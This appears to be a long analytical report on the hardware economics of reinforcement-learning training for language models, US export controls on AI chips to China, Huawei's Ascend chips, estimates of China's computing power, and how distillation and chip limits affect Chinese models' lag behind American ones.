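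Zero-advantage groups are most wasteful when generation takes up most of a run's time. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports that generating rollouts took about 95% of the time in its training runs, and proposes stopping some rollouts early when their group seems unlikely to provide a training signal. Choosing better tasks avoids more of this waste than stopping rollouts early. Raising the coding run's acceptance rate from 70% to 90% would increase output by 29%. Getting the same increase from hardware would require 55 additional H200s for generation, which would cost about $296 an hour.

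The limit can also change during a run. In Luo and colleagues' software-engineering run, the average response grew from 13,000 to 33,000 tokens over 60 steps. If the coding run's generation time grew in the same proportion, its output would fall by more than half, and the sandbox's share of rollout time would fall from 20% to 9%. A developer who bought CPUs based on first-day measurements would therefore have chosen the wrong hardware.

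### Which workloads fit each claim

SemiAnalysis takes the view that RL depends mainly on large numbers of GPUs. This is true of single-answer mathematics, where a run needs almost nothing else. It also holds for the cost of ordinary agentic coding, where GPUs account for about 95% of spending in the example. But more GPUs won't always make a coding run faster. Doubling the generator without adding sandboxes would leave the number of rollouts in progress the same, so much of the new capacity would be idle.

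Liu, Frye and Walters say that infrastructure is the bottleneck. Chen and colleagues make the milder claim that RL is as much an infrastructure problem as an algorithm problem. This emphasis on infrastructure fits agentic runs in which GPUs wait for sandboxes, stragglers or each other. Improving the software is the best remedy in those runs because the developer has already paid for the idle hardware. Once the generator and trainer are both busy with useful samples, little idle time is left to recover, and a larger run needs more GPUs.

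NVIDIA makes the strongest case for CPUs, citing Amdahl's law, which states that speeding up one part of a process leaves the other parts to limit the total time. The example shows this for a single rollout, where doubling the speed of generation raises sandbox time from a fifth of the total to a third. But a training run needs many rollouts per second, and a developer can usually make up for slower rollouts by running more at once. The argument is stronger for synchronous training, where no other work can fill the wait, and for runs with a strict limit on staleness. NVIDIA describes tests that finish too late for the next update, which wastes the tokens already generated.

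If the number of rollouts stays the same, running sandboxes 1.5 times as fast, the maximum claimed for Vera in this post, would raise output by 7% in the coding run and 36% in the simulation run. NVIDIA also says that a rack of 256 Vera CPUs can hold more than 22,500 sandboxes, which is almost exactly one per core. One core per sandbox suits simulations that compute continuously, but it is a lot for a coding sandbox that is idle 80% of the time.

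Wong and Patel report CPU shortages. A throughput model can't determine what laboratories are able to buy, but it does suggest how much a missing sandbox is worth. In the coding run, paying several times the usual price for the missing sandboxes would make sense, because the GPUs that each one keeps busy cost 17 times as much as the sandbox.

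## Which chips US export controls restrict and how they suit RL

GPUs account for most of the cost of a typical RL run, even when sandboxes or software limit its speed, and developers in China can't freely buy the best ones. Since 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. At first it restricted chips mainly based on their arithmetic speed, which matters most for the trainer. The generator depends more on memory bandwidth. Until April 2025, Nvidia could sell China the H20, a chip with low arithmetic speed but more memory bandwidth than the banned H100.

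### What the thresholds measure

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. It is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but its TPP stays the same because each number is half as long. If a chip's TPP varies by number format, the highest value counts.

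Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Restricting it stops manufacturers from avoiding the TPP limit by selling several small, fast chips instead of one large one.

Neither measure includes memory. BIS first published a memory-bandwidth limit for complete AI chips in January 2026. That limit affects only how officials review a licence application.

Most server CPUs fall well below the lowest TPP limit, 1,600. A processor with 128 cores, each performing 64 32-bit operations per cycle at 3 GHz, has a TPP of about 790. Some recent Intel processors have matrix units that let each core perform 1,024 16-bit operations per cycle. A 128-core model at 2 GHz would have a TPP of about 4,200, so exporters need to check such processors individually. Sandboxes don't need matrix units, so a Chinese developer can run them on other CPUs.

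A separate rule covers even ordinary hardware if the buyer will use it in a supercomputer in China. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, one of the product categories under this rule includes general-purpose processors, so CPUs for a very large Chinese cluster may also need a licence.

### October 2022 and October 2023

BIS announced the first controls on 7 October 2022. One aim was to limit China's ability to produce advanced military systems, according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022). A chip needed a licence only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

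Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's arithmetic speed but cut the speed of its links from 900 gigabytes a second to 400. The policy researchers Heim and Huang, writing on ChinaTalk in January 2025, judged that the H800 performed about as well as the H100 for DeepSeek's work. IFP says the H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the government blocked it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by dropping the test for link speed. Data-centre chips now needed a licence if their TPP was at least 4,800, or if their TPP was at least 1,600 and their performance density was at least 5.92. A lower tier covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

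Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under these limits. Its TPP is 2,368, just below 2,400, and its density is about 2.9, so it avoids both parts of the lower tier. The limits did not restrict memory, so Nvidia could give it 96 GB with a bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes a second.

### The H20 in 2025

In spring 2025, IFP reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for more than $16 billion. It argued that these sales would probably break the supercomputer rule. To stay below the rule's limit, the companies would have had to spread the chips over about 500 data centres with fewer than 2,700 chips each.

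Shortly afterwards, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it H20 exports violated the supercomputer rule. The government did this by letter, so the published thresholds stayed the same. Nvidia announced that July that it expected to receive licences for the H20, and BIS began granting them in August.

### The H200 rule of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The bureau previously presumed it would deny licences to export these chips to China, but now reviews each application individually. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 is well below both limits, while the MI325X's TPP of about 20,900 is just under the limit.

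A seller has to meet several conditions:

- Sales to China must not delay orders from US customers or take factory capacity away from chips for them.
- The total TPP of a product that the seller exports to China can't exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers.
- An independent US laboratory has to test a sample from every shipment.
- The buyer has to screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely, and the chips can't go to military users.

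The change covers only exports from the United States. BIS still presumes denial for chips shipped to China from a third country.

One licence condition could affect open models. If the buyer rents out the chips, the seller must verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will transfer model weights trained on them to anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this could stop a Chinese developer that rents H200s from publishing its weights the way DeepSeek and Qwen publish theirs. The condition does not mention open releases, so BIS may not apply it that way.

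### Companies outside China and rented chips

Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to sell these chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever the companies operate. Sellers became unsure whether this still applied after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that the requirement still applies. An exporter therefore needs a licence to sell H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

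Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in South-East Asia bought the chips and rented them to Chinese companies, an arrangement that appeared to be legal. BIS had said that providing computing capacity was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

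The Bureau of Industry and Security restricted this business with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that they know provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US companies.

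"Large" means more than 12 million TPP (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), or about 750 H100s or H200s (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if a data centre starts using them for such customers (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence, which BIS guidance issued on 1 December says is until 17 February 2027 (VOA, 2026).

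BIS also maintains that some of these rentals were already illegal, because the 2023 rule banned exporting chips "for" a Chinese company. That claim exposes older deals to enforcement, but the National Law Review and Morrison Foerster are both sceptical of it.

### What the rental limit means for an RL run

Smaller RL runs fit under the limit. The 512 H800s that DeepSeek used to train R1 have a combined TPP of about 8.1 million, whereas the 2,048 it used to pre-train V3 have 32 million. A developer with 750 H100s could run R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours in less than six days. Beam's RL jobs, configured for up to 10,496 GPUs, would far exceed the limit.

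The limit is also based only on arithmetic speed, which favours older chips for generating rollouts. Nvidia's GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000 because it is very fast with 4-bit numbers, so 200 of them reach the limit. Together they can read memory at about 1,600 terabytes a second, compared with 3,600 terabytes a second for the 750 H200s allowed under the same limit.

A developer might try to spread its generator over several data centres, each below the limit. Asynchronous training makes this technically possible, but Morrison Foerster notes that BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads over a network. It is less clear how BIS would treat unrelated companies that each rent out a few servers.

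CPU servers without accelerators do not count towards the 12 million, so a Chinese developer can still rent sandboxes abroad. Sandboxes also produce far less network traffic than new weights do.

### The chips compared

The table gives the manufacturers' ratings. Daggers mark calculated columns. The second-to-last column shows how many FLOP a chip can perform in the time it takes to read one byte from memory.

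| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Links to other chips (GB/s) | FLOP per byte† | TPP† |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 | 295 | 15,800 |
| H800 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | 400 | 295 | 15,800 |
| H20 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 | 900 | 37 | 2,400 |
| H200 | 989 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 | 206 | 15,800 |
| GB300 | 2,500 | 288 | 8.0 | 1,800 | 313 | 60,000 |
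| Ascend 910C | 752 | 128 | 3.2 | 784 | 235 | 12,000 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 (8-bit) | 128 | 1.6 | 2,000 | – | 8,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 (8-bit) | 144 | 4.0 | 2,000 | – | 8,000 |

The Ascend 950 figures come from Huawei's September 2025 announcement, before either version was on sale. Huawei intended the 950PR for reading prompts and recommendation systems, and the 950DT for generating text and for training. The 950DT's faster memory would matter a great deal for RL.

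The earlier memory calculation for Qwen3-235B, with rollouts of 32,000 tokens, gives a rough idea of how each chip would perform in RL. It counts only the time spent reading memory, so real speeds would be lower, especially on the H800, which has slower links between chips.

| Chip | Full-length rollouts on eight chips† | Highest generation speed (tokens per second per chip)† | Arithmetic for training, relative to H200† |
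|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H800 | 27 | 250 | 1.0 |
| H20 | 36 | 330 | 0.15 |
| H200 | 63 | 490 | 1.0 |
| GB300 | 151 | 1,040 | 2.5 |
| Ascend 910C | 55 | 310 | 0.76 |

In this example, the H20 generates about a third more tokens than the H100, even though it has less than a sixth of the arithmetic speed. This advantage is somewhat larger than the 20% that IFP and ChinaTalk report for inference.

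The H20 is much less suitable for the trainer. In Chen and colleagues' run, the H200s that trained Qwen3-235B reached an MFU of only 10.5%, or about 104 trillion FLOP per second each. An H20 would need an MFU of 70% to match that, which is implausible for this workload.

That run used 192 H200s for generation and 64 for training. By these figures, about 285 H20s could replace the generation chips. Replacing the training chips would take about 430 H20s at the same MFU, or about 110 at 40% MFU, which is possible because a slower chip spends less of its time waiting for data. An H20-only cluster would therefore need 1.6 to 2.8 times as many chips as the original.

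A mixed cluster makes better use of the H20. A developer with 285 H20s for generation and 64 H800s for training would have roughly the capacity of the original run, if the model fits in the H800s' smaller memory. Many Chinese developers bought H800s while they were legal, so H20s could have supplied the generation chips, the part of an RL cluster these developers needed most.

### Did the controls leave RL open?

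Heim and Huang made this argument in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1. They agreed that the H20 was worse than the H800 for training, but pointed out that generating synthetic data and running RL depend more on memory than on arithmetic. BIS had restricted separate sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024, yet Nvidia could still sell China H20s, which contain the same kind of memory. Heim and Huang called on the government to address this.

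In *Ban the H20*, an article for ChinaTalk, Venkat Somala goes further and argues that the shift towards inference favours China for three reasons. China could buy H20s, older chips remain useful for inference, and many Chinese companies own small, scattered GPU clusters that are poor for pre-training but can serve models well. If the network can deliver new weights quickly enough, these clusters could also generate rollouts, because one copy of Qwen3-235B needs only eight GPUs.

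Somala suggests that a chip one generation old might deliver 60–70% of the inference performance of a current one, which looks too optimistic for long rollouts. In the Qwen3-235B example, the H100 runs at about 24% of the GB300's speed. Part of the gap comes from bandwidth, since the H100 has 42% of the GB300's. The rest comes from memory capacity, because the GB300 can hold more than five times as many rollouts, so each reading of the weights serves more of them.

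Somala also argues that efficient software multiplies the value of China's chips. If the US had 15 times as much hardware but China were 30 times as efficient, China could run twice as much inference. This assumes that US companies would not adopt the same methods, although DeepSeek publishes many of them. Heim and Huang, by contrast, argue that efficiency gains also let companies with larger clusters build more powerful systems.

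**DeepSeek's models and the H20.** The H20's advantage also depends on the model. In DeepSeek-V3, 128 attention heads share one compressed cache entry for each token in each layer. The GPU reads the entry's 1,152 bytes and performs about 280,000 FLOP with them, or roughly 240 FLOP per byte. The H20 can perform only 37 FLOP in the time it takes to read a byte, so its arithmetic speed limits this part of generation. An H100 could do this work more than five times as fast.

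Somala recognises that DeepSeek's design makes short and medium-length tasks depend more on arithmetic, but says that long ones remain limited by memory. On the H20, that seems to be wrong for attention, because DeepSeek's attention performs 240 FLOP per byte however long the text is. The H20 is therefore strong at generating rollouts with Qwen3-235B but much weaker with DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 uses the same attention design as R1, the model that first drew interest to the H20.

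To close the gap, IFP proposed that BIS either restrict any data-centre chip that comes with controlled HBM or add memory bandwidth to the tests that decide whether a chip needs a licence. The January 2026 rule uses memory bandwidth only to decide which licence applications get a more favourable review. A new chip with the H20's arithmetic performance and even faster memory would still fall below the TPP and density limits, though the government could restrict it with another letter.

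The same rule also made the H20 less important, because Chinese buyers can get the H200 if BIS approves the sale. The H200 generates about 1.5 times as fast as the H20 in the Qwen3-235B example and has 6.7 times the arithmetic throughput for training. For RL, it is better than any chip Nvidia could legally sell to China in 2024. How much the controls restrict RL therefore depends heavily on how many licences BIS grants and how many of the approved chips reach Chinese developers.

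The November 2026 rule is stricter. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use, but its limit on rented computing power applies equally to RL, pre-training and inference. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also covers data centres that train models for Chinese companies. A Chinese developer therefore can't avoid the rule by paying a foreign company to do a large RL run.

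### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative. Judging by its specifications, the 910C is a reasonable chip for RL, with 96% of the H100's memory bandwidth, 76% of its arithmetic speed and 60% more memory. In the Qwen3-235B example, it could generate rollouts faster than an H100 because more of them fit in memory at once.

ChinaTalk credits DeepSeek with getting 60% of the H100's inference performance out of the 910C by optimising its software, and IFP says the chip reportedly reaches the same figure. Neither names the model or the workload. If the figure is typical, the 910C performs worse than either its bandwidth or its arithmetic speed would suggest. Likely reasons are its software and the need to move data between the two dies (separate pieces of silicon) in each chip.

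In 2025, Huawei researchers also reported pre-training Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion weights, on about 6,000 Ascend processors with an MFU of 30%. That is within the 15–35% range Denain and Wu assume for Nvidia's H800. But the result comes from the chips' maker and is for pre-training rather than RL.

RL requires more from the software because inference and training must both work well, exchange weights and calculate nearly the same token probabilities. vLLM and verl both support Ascend, so developers can build on existing software. Generating rollouts on Ascend would free scarce Nvidia GPUs for training, but it would probably widen the gap between the inference and training probabilities because the chips use different low-level software. Khatri and colleagues found that even a small gap can lower the maximum performance a model can reach.

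Huawei can't make enough Ascend chips to replace Nvidia's. It planned to produce around 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, far fewer than Chinese companies wanted, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Hindustan Times. US controls on chip-making equipment make it hard for Chinese factories to produce more.

For RL, the shortage of bandwidth is worse than the shortage of chips. If each of the 750,000 Huawei chips had the 910C's bandwidth, together they could read 2.4 million terabytes a second. The 1.3 million H20s that three Chinese companies ordered in 2025 would have provided 5.2 million, more than twice as much. With the 950PR's announced bandwidth, the Huawei chips would provide only 1.2 million.

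Huawei made many of its earlier chips from parts it acquired before the rules tightened. IFP says Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. Each 910C uses two dies, so that is enough for about one million chips.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was another constraint, because Chinese companies could not make it in large quantities. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* describes the December 2024 rule as the first US control aimed at memory for AI hardware. According to IFP, news of the rule leaked nearly six months before it took effect, and Huawei used the time to stockpile more than a year's supply of HBM. Once the stockpile runs out, Huawei has to use Chinese memory. Huawei says it developed the HBM in its Ascend 950PR and 950DT chips itself, and how much it can produce will affect how useful Ascend is for generating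 rollouts.

Huawei connects very large numbers of chips to make up for their weaker individual performance, and it says its clusters approach the performance of the most advanced US hardware. Outside analysis suggests that their total computing power is still small. Huawei has installed many of its chips at one of China's largest data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI estimates that the site has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest US data centre.

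DeepSeek's next flagship model, V5, may be the most important test so far of training on Ascend chips. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that DeepSeek has been training V5 on them, and The Information had earlier reported that it planned to. DeepSeek did not respond to the Journal's request for comment, so it is not publicly known how many chips it is using, whether the run is going well, or whether it is also using Nvidia GPUs.

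Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that 2027 will be critical for showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the real benchmark will be how well models trained entirely on Chinese chips perform.

V5 could pass that test without showing much about how well Ascend suits RL. If DeepSeek pre-trains the model on Ascend but generates its rollouts on Nvidia GPUs, the result will mainly be evidence about Ascend's arithmetic, network and reliability over a long run. A technical report that listed the chips, GPU-hours and MFU separately for pre-training, rollout generation and gradient updates would be much more informative. DeepSeek gave GPU-hours and chip types for R1, so it might publish some of these figures for V5.

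## Whether chip limits have slowed Chinese reasoning models

US chip controls can slow Chinese reasoning models only if they leave Chinese developers with fewer or worse chips, the shortage prevents experiments or training runs, and losing those runs makes the models weaker or delays them. The evidence is strong for the first step and weaker for the later ones, because developers can partly make up for missing chips by training on the answers of American models.

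### Where China's computing power comes from

Chips rented in data centres abroad provide nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips provide a further fifth, more than 40% in total, according to Institute for Progress figures reported in Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

IFP counted Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and rented foreign cloud capacity, according to ServerNews' Russian-language report *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The total was equivalent to 4.6 million H100s, about 1 million of them rented. IFP expected 8.8 million in 2027, with 2.8 million rented, but it made that forecast before the US restricted rentals in November 2026.

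Smuggling is the hardest part to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence, in indictments and press investigations, that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is higher, at 660,000, because much smuggling goes undetected. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* separately put the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents in April 2026, and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* revised the rented share in November. Daggers mark numbers calculated from the published ones.

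| Estimate | Total (H100-equivalents) | Rented abroad | Smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | about 2 million† | – | 660,000, about a third |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 2.8 million | over 900,000†, more than a third | – |
| IFP, 2026 | 4.6 million | 1 million, nearly a quarter | about 900,000†, a fifth |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | about 6 million† | 1.2 million, a fifth | – |

The estimates of rented chips agree fairly well, at roughly 1 million, so the shares differ mainly because the estimated totals differ. A second ChinaTalk article, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, also arrived at 2.8 million by estimating how much computing power China's AI workloads need. This is weak confirmation, since the article describes its method as relying on much more guesswork than counting chips does.

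An H100-equivalent also measures only arithmetic speed, which makes it a poor unit for RL. The 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies ordered in 2025 would count as about 195,000 H100s, but in the earlier Qwen3-235B example they could generate as many tokens as 1.7 million H100s. Totals in H100-equivalents therefore understate how many rollouts China's chips can produce.

Rented chips matter out of proportion to their share of the total, because they sit in larger clusters and include newer generations. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up a third of the computing power China can use to train its most advanced models. It also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the GB300) in six leading models from four Chinese developers. Those developers could only have obtained these chips by renting or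 smuggling them.

Prices are good evidence that the controls make chips scarce. A rack of Nvidia B300s that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere sold for $2.8 million in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Part of the difference pays smugglers for their risk, but few buyers would pay nearly five times the normal price if they could easily get equivalent chips. Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026, but these are mostly useful for simpler work such as processing prompts and are poorly suited to generating rollouts.

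Beijing is partly responsible for the shortage. The US now licenses sales of the H200, but China has in effect blocked imports to protect its chip industry. IFP had estimated that Chinese developers with H200s could build supercomputers close to the best American ones at about 50% higher cost. Many H200s are reportedly in storage in Hong Kong, and Hindustan Times suggests that Beijing could let some in if the shortage gets worse.

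### From missing chips to missing runs

Evidence on whether chip limits have led Chinese developers to cancel experiments is indirect, because cancelled experiments usually leave no public record. Much of it concerns developers' efforts to avoid cancelling runs. Jacobs reports in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* that both companies began moving training to South-East Asia in April 2025, when the US government restricted the H20 chip. The account comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times.

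80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025, each with 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers, which at the usual eight GPUs each would hold about 2,400 chips, three times what the new rule allows without a licence.

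Until November 2026, these workarounds let Chinese companies continue large training runs, though the controls made the runs more expensive, time-consuming and awkward. Replacing the rented capacity with clusters inside China would be difficult. According to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal that domestic clusters built with smuggled chips are far from enough to meet demand for training.

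### What DeepSeek-R1 proved about the controls

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Many people concluded that US chip export controls had failed, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company wanted to sell more chips to China. Denying Chinese companies better chips seemed pointless if one of them could nearly match OpenAI's reasoning models so cheaply.

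R1 is a poor test of the chip limits because DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which are similar to the banned H100 and were legal to sell to China until the US tightened its export controls in October 2023. At most, it is evidence that the first version of the controls was badly designed.

The controls also take years to have their full effect because developers keep the chips they already own. Lennart Heim made both points in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview published shortly before R1's release, when people were drawing the same conclusion from DeepSeek's earlier models. He noted that DeepSeek had reportedly bought 20,000 A100s before the controls tightened, about as many chips as leading systems needed at the time. He expected the gap to widen if later systems needed millions.

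The well-known figure of about $6 million for R1 is also misleading, because it covers only the final runs of V3 and R1. If those runs used 10–23% of research compute, as final runs did at the companies Denain and Wu studied, developing both models took $26 million to $61 million of computing power. A company without a large stock of chips would have struggled to obtain that much.

DeepSeek published its more efficient methods, so American companies, which have far more chips, could use them too. Some people argue that scarcity makes Chinese developers better at finding such methods. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason to expect this because companies with more computing power can run more experiments.

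These replies were convincing in early 2025 but have weakened since, because Chinese labs have kept releasing models close behind the leaders. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 took fourth place in a general ranking of models in June 2026. A month later, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to lead the coding leaderboard run by Arena, a model-comparison site. Old H800s are much less likely to explain models released almost three years after the rules changed.

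But if DePue is right about the Blackwell chips, several recent Chinese models depended on hardware that the US had banned from sale to China. Their success would then show that chips got past the controls, but it would be much weaker evidence of how well Chinese developers would have done without those chips.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually express the gap between Chinese and American models as the number of months since an American model reached the same score. On Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, but the gap between open and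 closed models is not the same as the gap between Chinese and American ones.

NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports a similar trend in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Leading Chinese open models were four to seven months behind on these tests in July 2026, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

Estimates of the lag depend on which tests researchers use. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* cites Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, who found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions are secret. He thinks Chinese developers may be training towards the public tests, possibly without meaning to. Release dates may also hide part of the gap, because American companies often keep their best models internal for months. ChinaTalk adds two months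 to the lag to account for this.

By November 2026, Chinese models' lag behind American ones was no longer clearly shrinking. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites Epoch AI's estimate that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On Artificial Analysis's index, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Artificial Analysis had just changed its method, so these scores can't be compared with older ones. The article's figure of "up to nine months" is a projection.

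The chip controls could have slowed Chinese developers even if their lag shrank while the controls were in force. To know, we would have to compare their models with the ones they would have trained with unrestricted access to chips, which nobody can measure directly.

### Distillation as a substitute for computing power

IFP tried to use computing power to estimate how far American developers should be ahead of Chinese ones. According to ChinaTalk, the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power, which by past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. The observed gap is about half that, and IFP attributes the smaller gap to distillation from American models.

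The numbers imply a simple rule. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, and 13 months divided by four is 3.25, so:

lead in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂(US compute / Chinese compute)

If distillation recovers 6.5 months, it is worth two doublings, which matches 80,000 Hours' statement that distillation is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

The 13 months can't all be due to export controls, because Chinese developers also have less money. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If Chinese developers could have afforded an eighth of American computing power without the controls, instead of a sixteenth, the controls would account for 3.25 of the 13 months by this rule. If they could have afforded a quarter, the controls would account for 6.5 months.

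Distillation's share is also uncertain. IFP based its estimate partly on DeepSeek's experiments with R1, and ChinaTalk describes the available evidence as useful but scarce. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that in one of DeepSeek's experiments, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from a stronger model. This shows that distillation can work very well on a small model, but not how much it adds to a flagship model that already performs almost as well as its teacher.

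Followers have other advantages that could explain part of the 6.5 months. They can copy techniques that others have already shown to work, and buy RL environments later at much lower prices. ChinaTalk gives the hypothetical example of a developer that waits a few months, pays a tenth of the original price for the same environments and data, and can spend the savings elsewhere.

Distillation is a particularly good substitute for RLVR because a developer can start with successful attempts already generated on another company's GPUs, instead of generating many rollouts itself to find the ones worth learning from. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Moonshot, one of the companies accused, has denied that Kimi K3's performance came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture.

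According to a Chinese technology blog's paraphrase of a private talk, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not distil other companies' models, and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. ByteDance has more money and chips than the Chinese start-ups, so this suggests that distillation matters a great deal. But Zhang had an obvious interest in blaming the company's principles for its weaker models.

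American companies have made distillation harder by hiding their models' reasoning and blocking suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at extracting hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Both figures come from companies assessing their own defences, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them.

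Agentic coding is harder to protect. A developer programming with Claude has to see the model's edits and commands, since most of them run on the developer's machine. ChinaTalk points out that Chinese companies can train on these actions, check the resulting code with tests, and then do their own RL. Even a successful crackdown would therefore leave them with a useful starting point for RLVR on code.

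### The delays of late 2026

In November 2026, Chinese developers began to miss or postpone releases. The most detailed account is a Reuters article published in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Much of it relies on unnamed sources, and most of the statements from that month are forecasts.

| Developer | Claim | Who said it | Status |
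|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5 missed its planned November release | Two unnamed people | Already happened |
| Z.ai | Release could slip to early 2027 or later | One unnamed person | Forecast |
| Moonshot | Six months between major releases could become 12 or more | One unnamed person | Forecast, if it loses all overseas computing power |
| Moonshot | Kimi K4 could slip to around the middle of 2027 | The same person | Forecast |
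| Tencent | Training of its Hunyuan models will slow and updates will be late | Martin Lau, president | Forecast |
| Alibaba | Its shortage of computing power could worsen over two years | Eddie Wu, chief executive | Forecast |

The new limit on rented chips probably did not cause the one delay that had already happened, that of GLM-5.5. The limit took effect only about a week before Reuters reported the delay, and existing suppliers still had time to get a licence. One Reuters source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation and mentioned the chip rule only as a reason for further delay. Tom's Hardware cites the same Reuters reporting but attributes the delay to reduced access to chips.

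Moonshot is a better test of the chip rule because it prefers to rent overseas. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. At that pace, K4 would be due around January 2027. One of the sources told Reuters that capacity in China could not make up for losing all of Moonshot's overseas access. But Moonshot may not lose all of it, because it has been trying to rent more in Europe and US officials will consider licences case by case. The new safeguards against distillation had slowed the company too, and it had reportedly started using Google's and Meta's models instead.

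The statements from Tencent and Alibaba are stronger evidence because named executives made them to investors. But neither executive quantified the delay, and both companies have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips. Wu also said an existing deficit could get worse, so Alibaba's shortage began before the rule.

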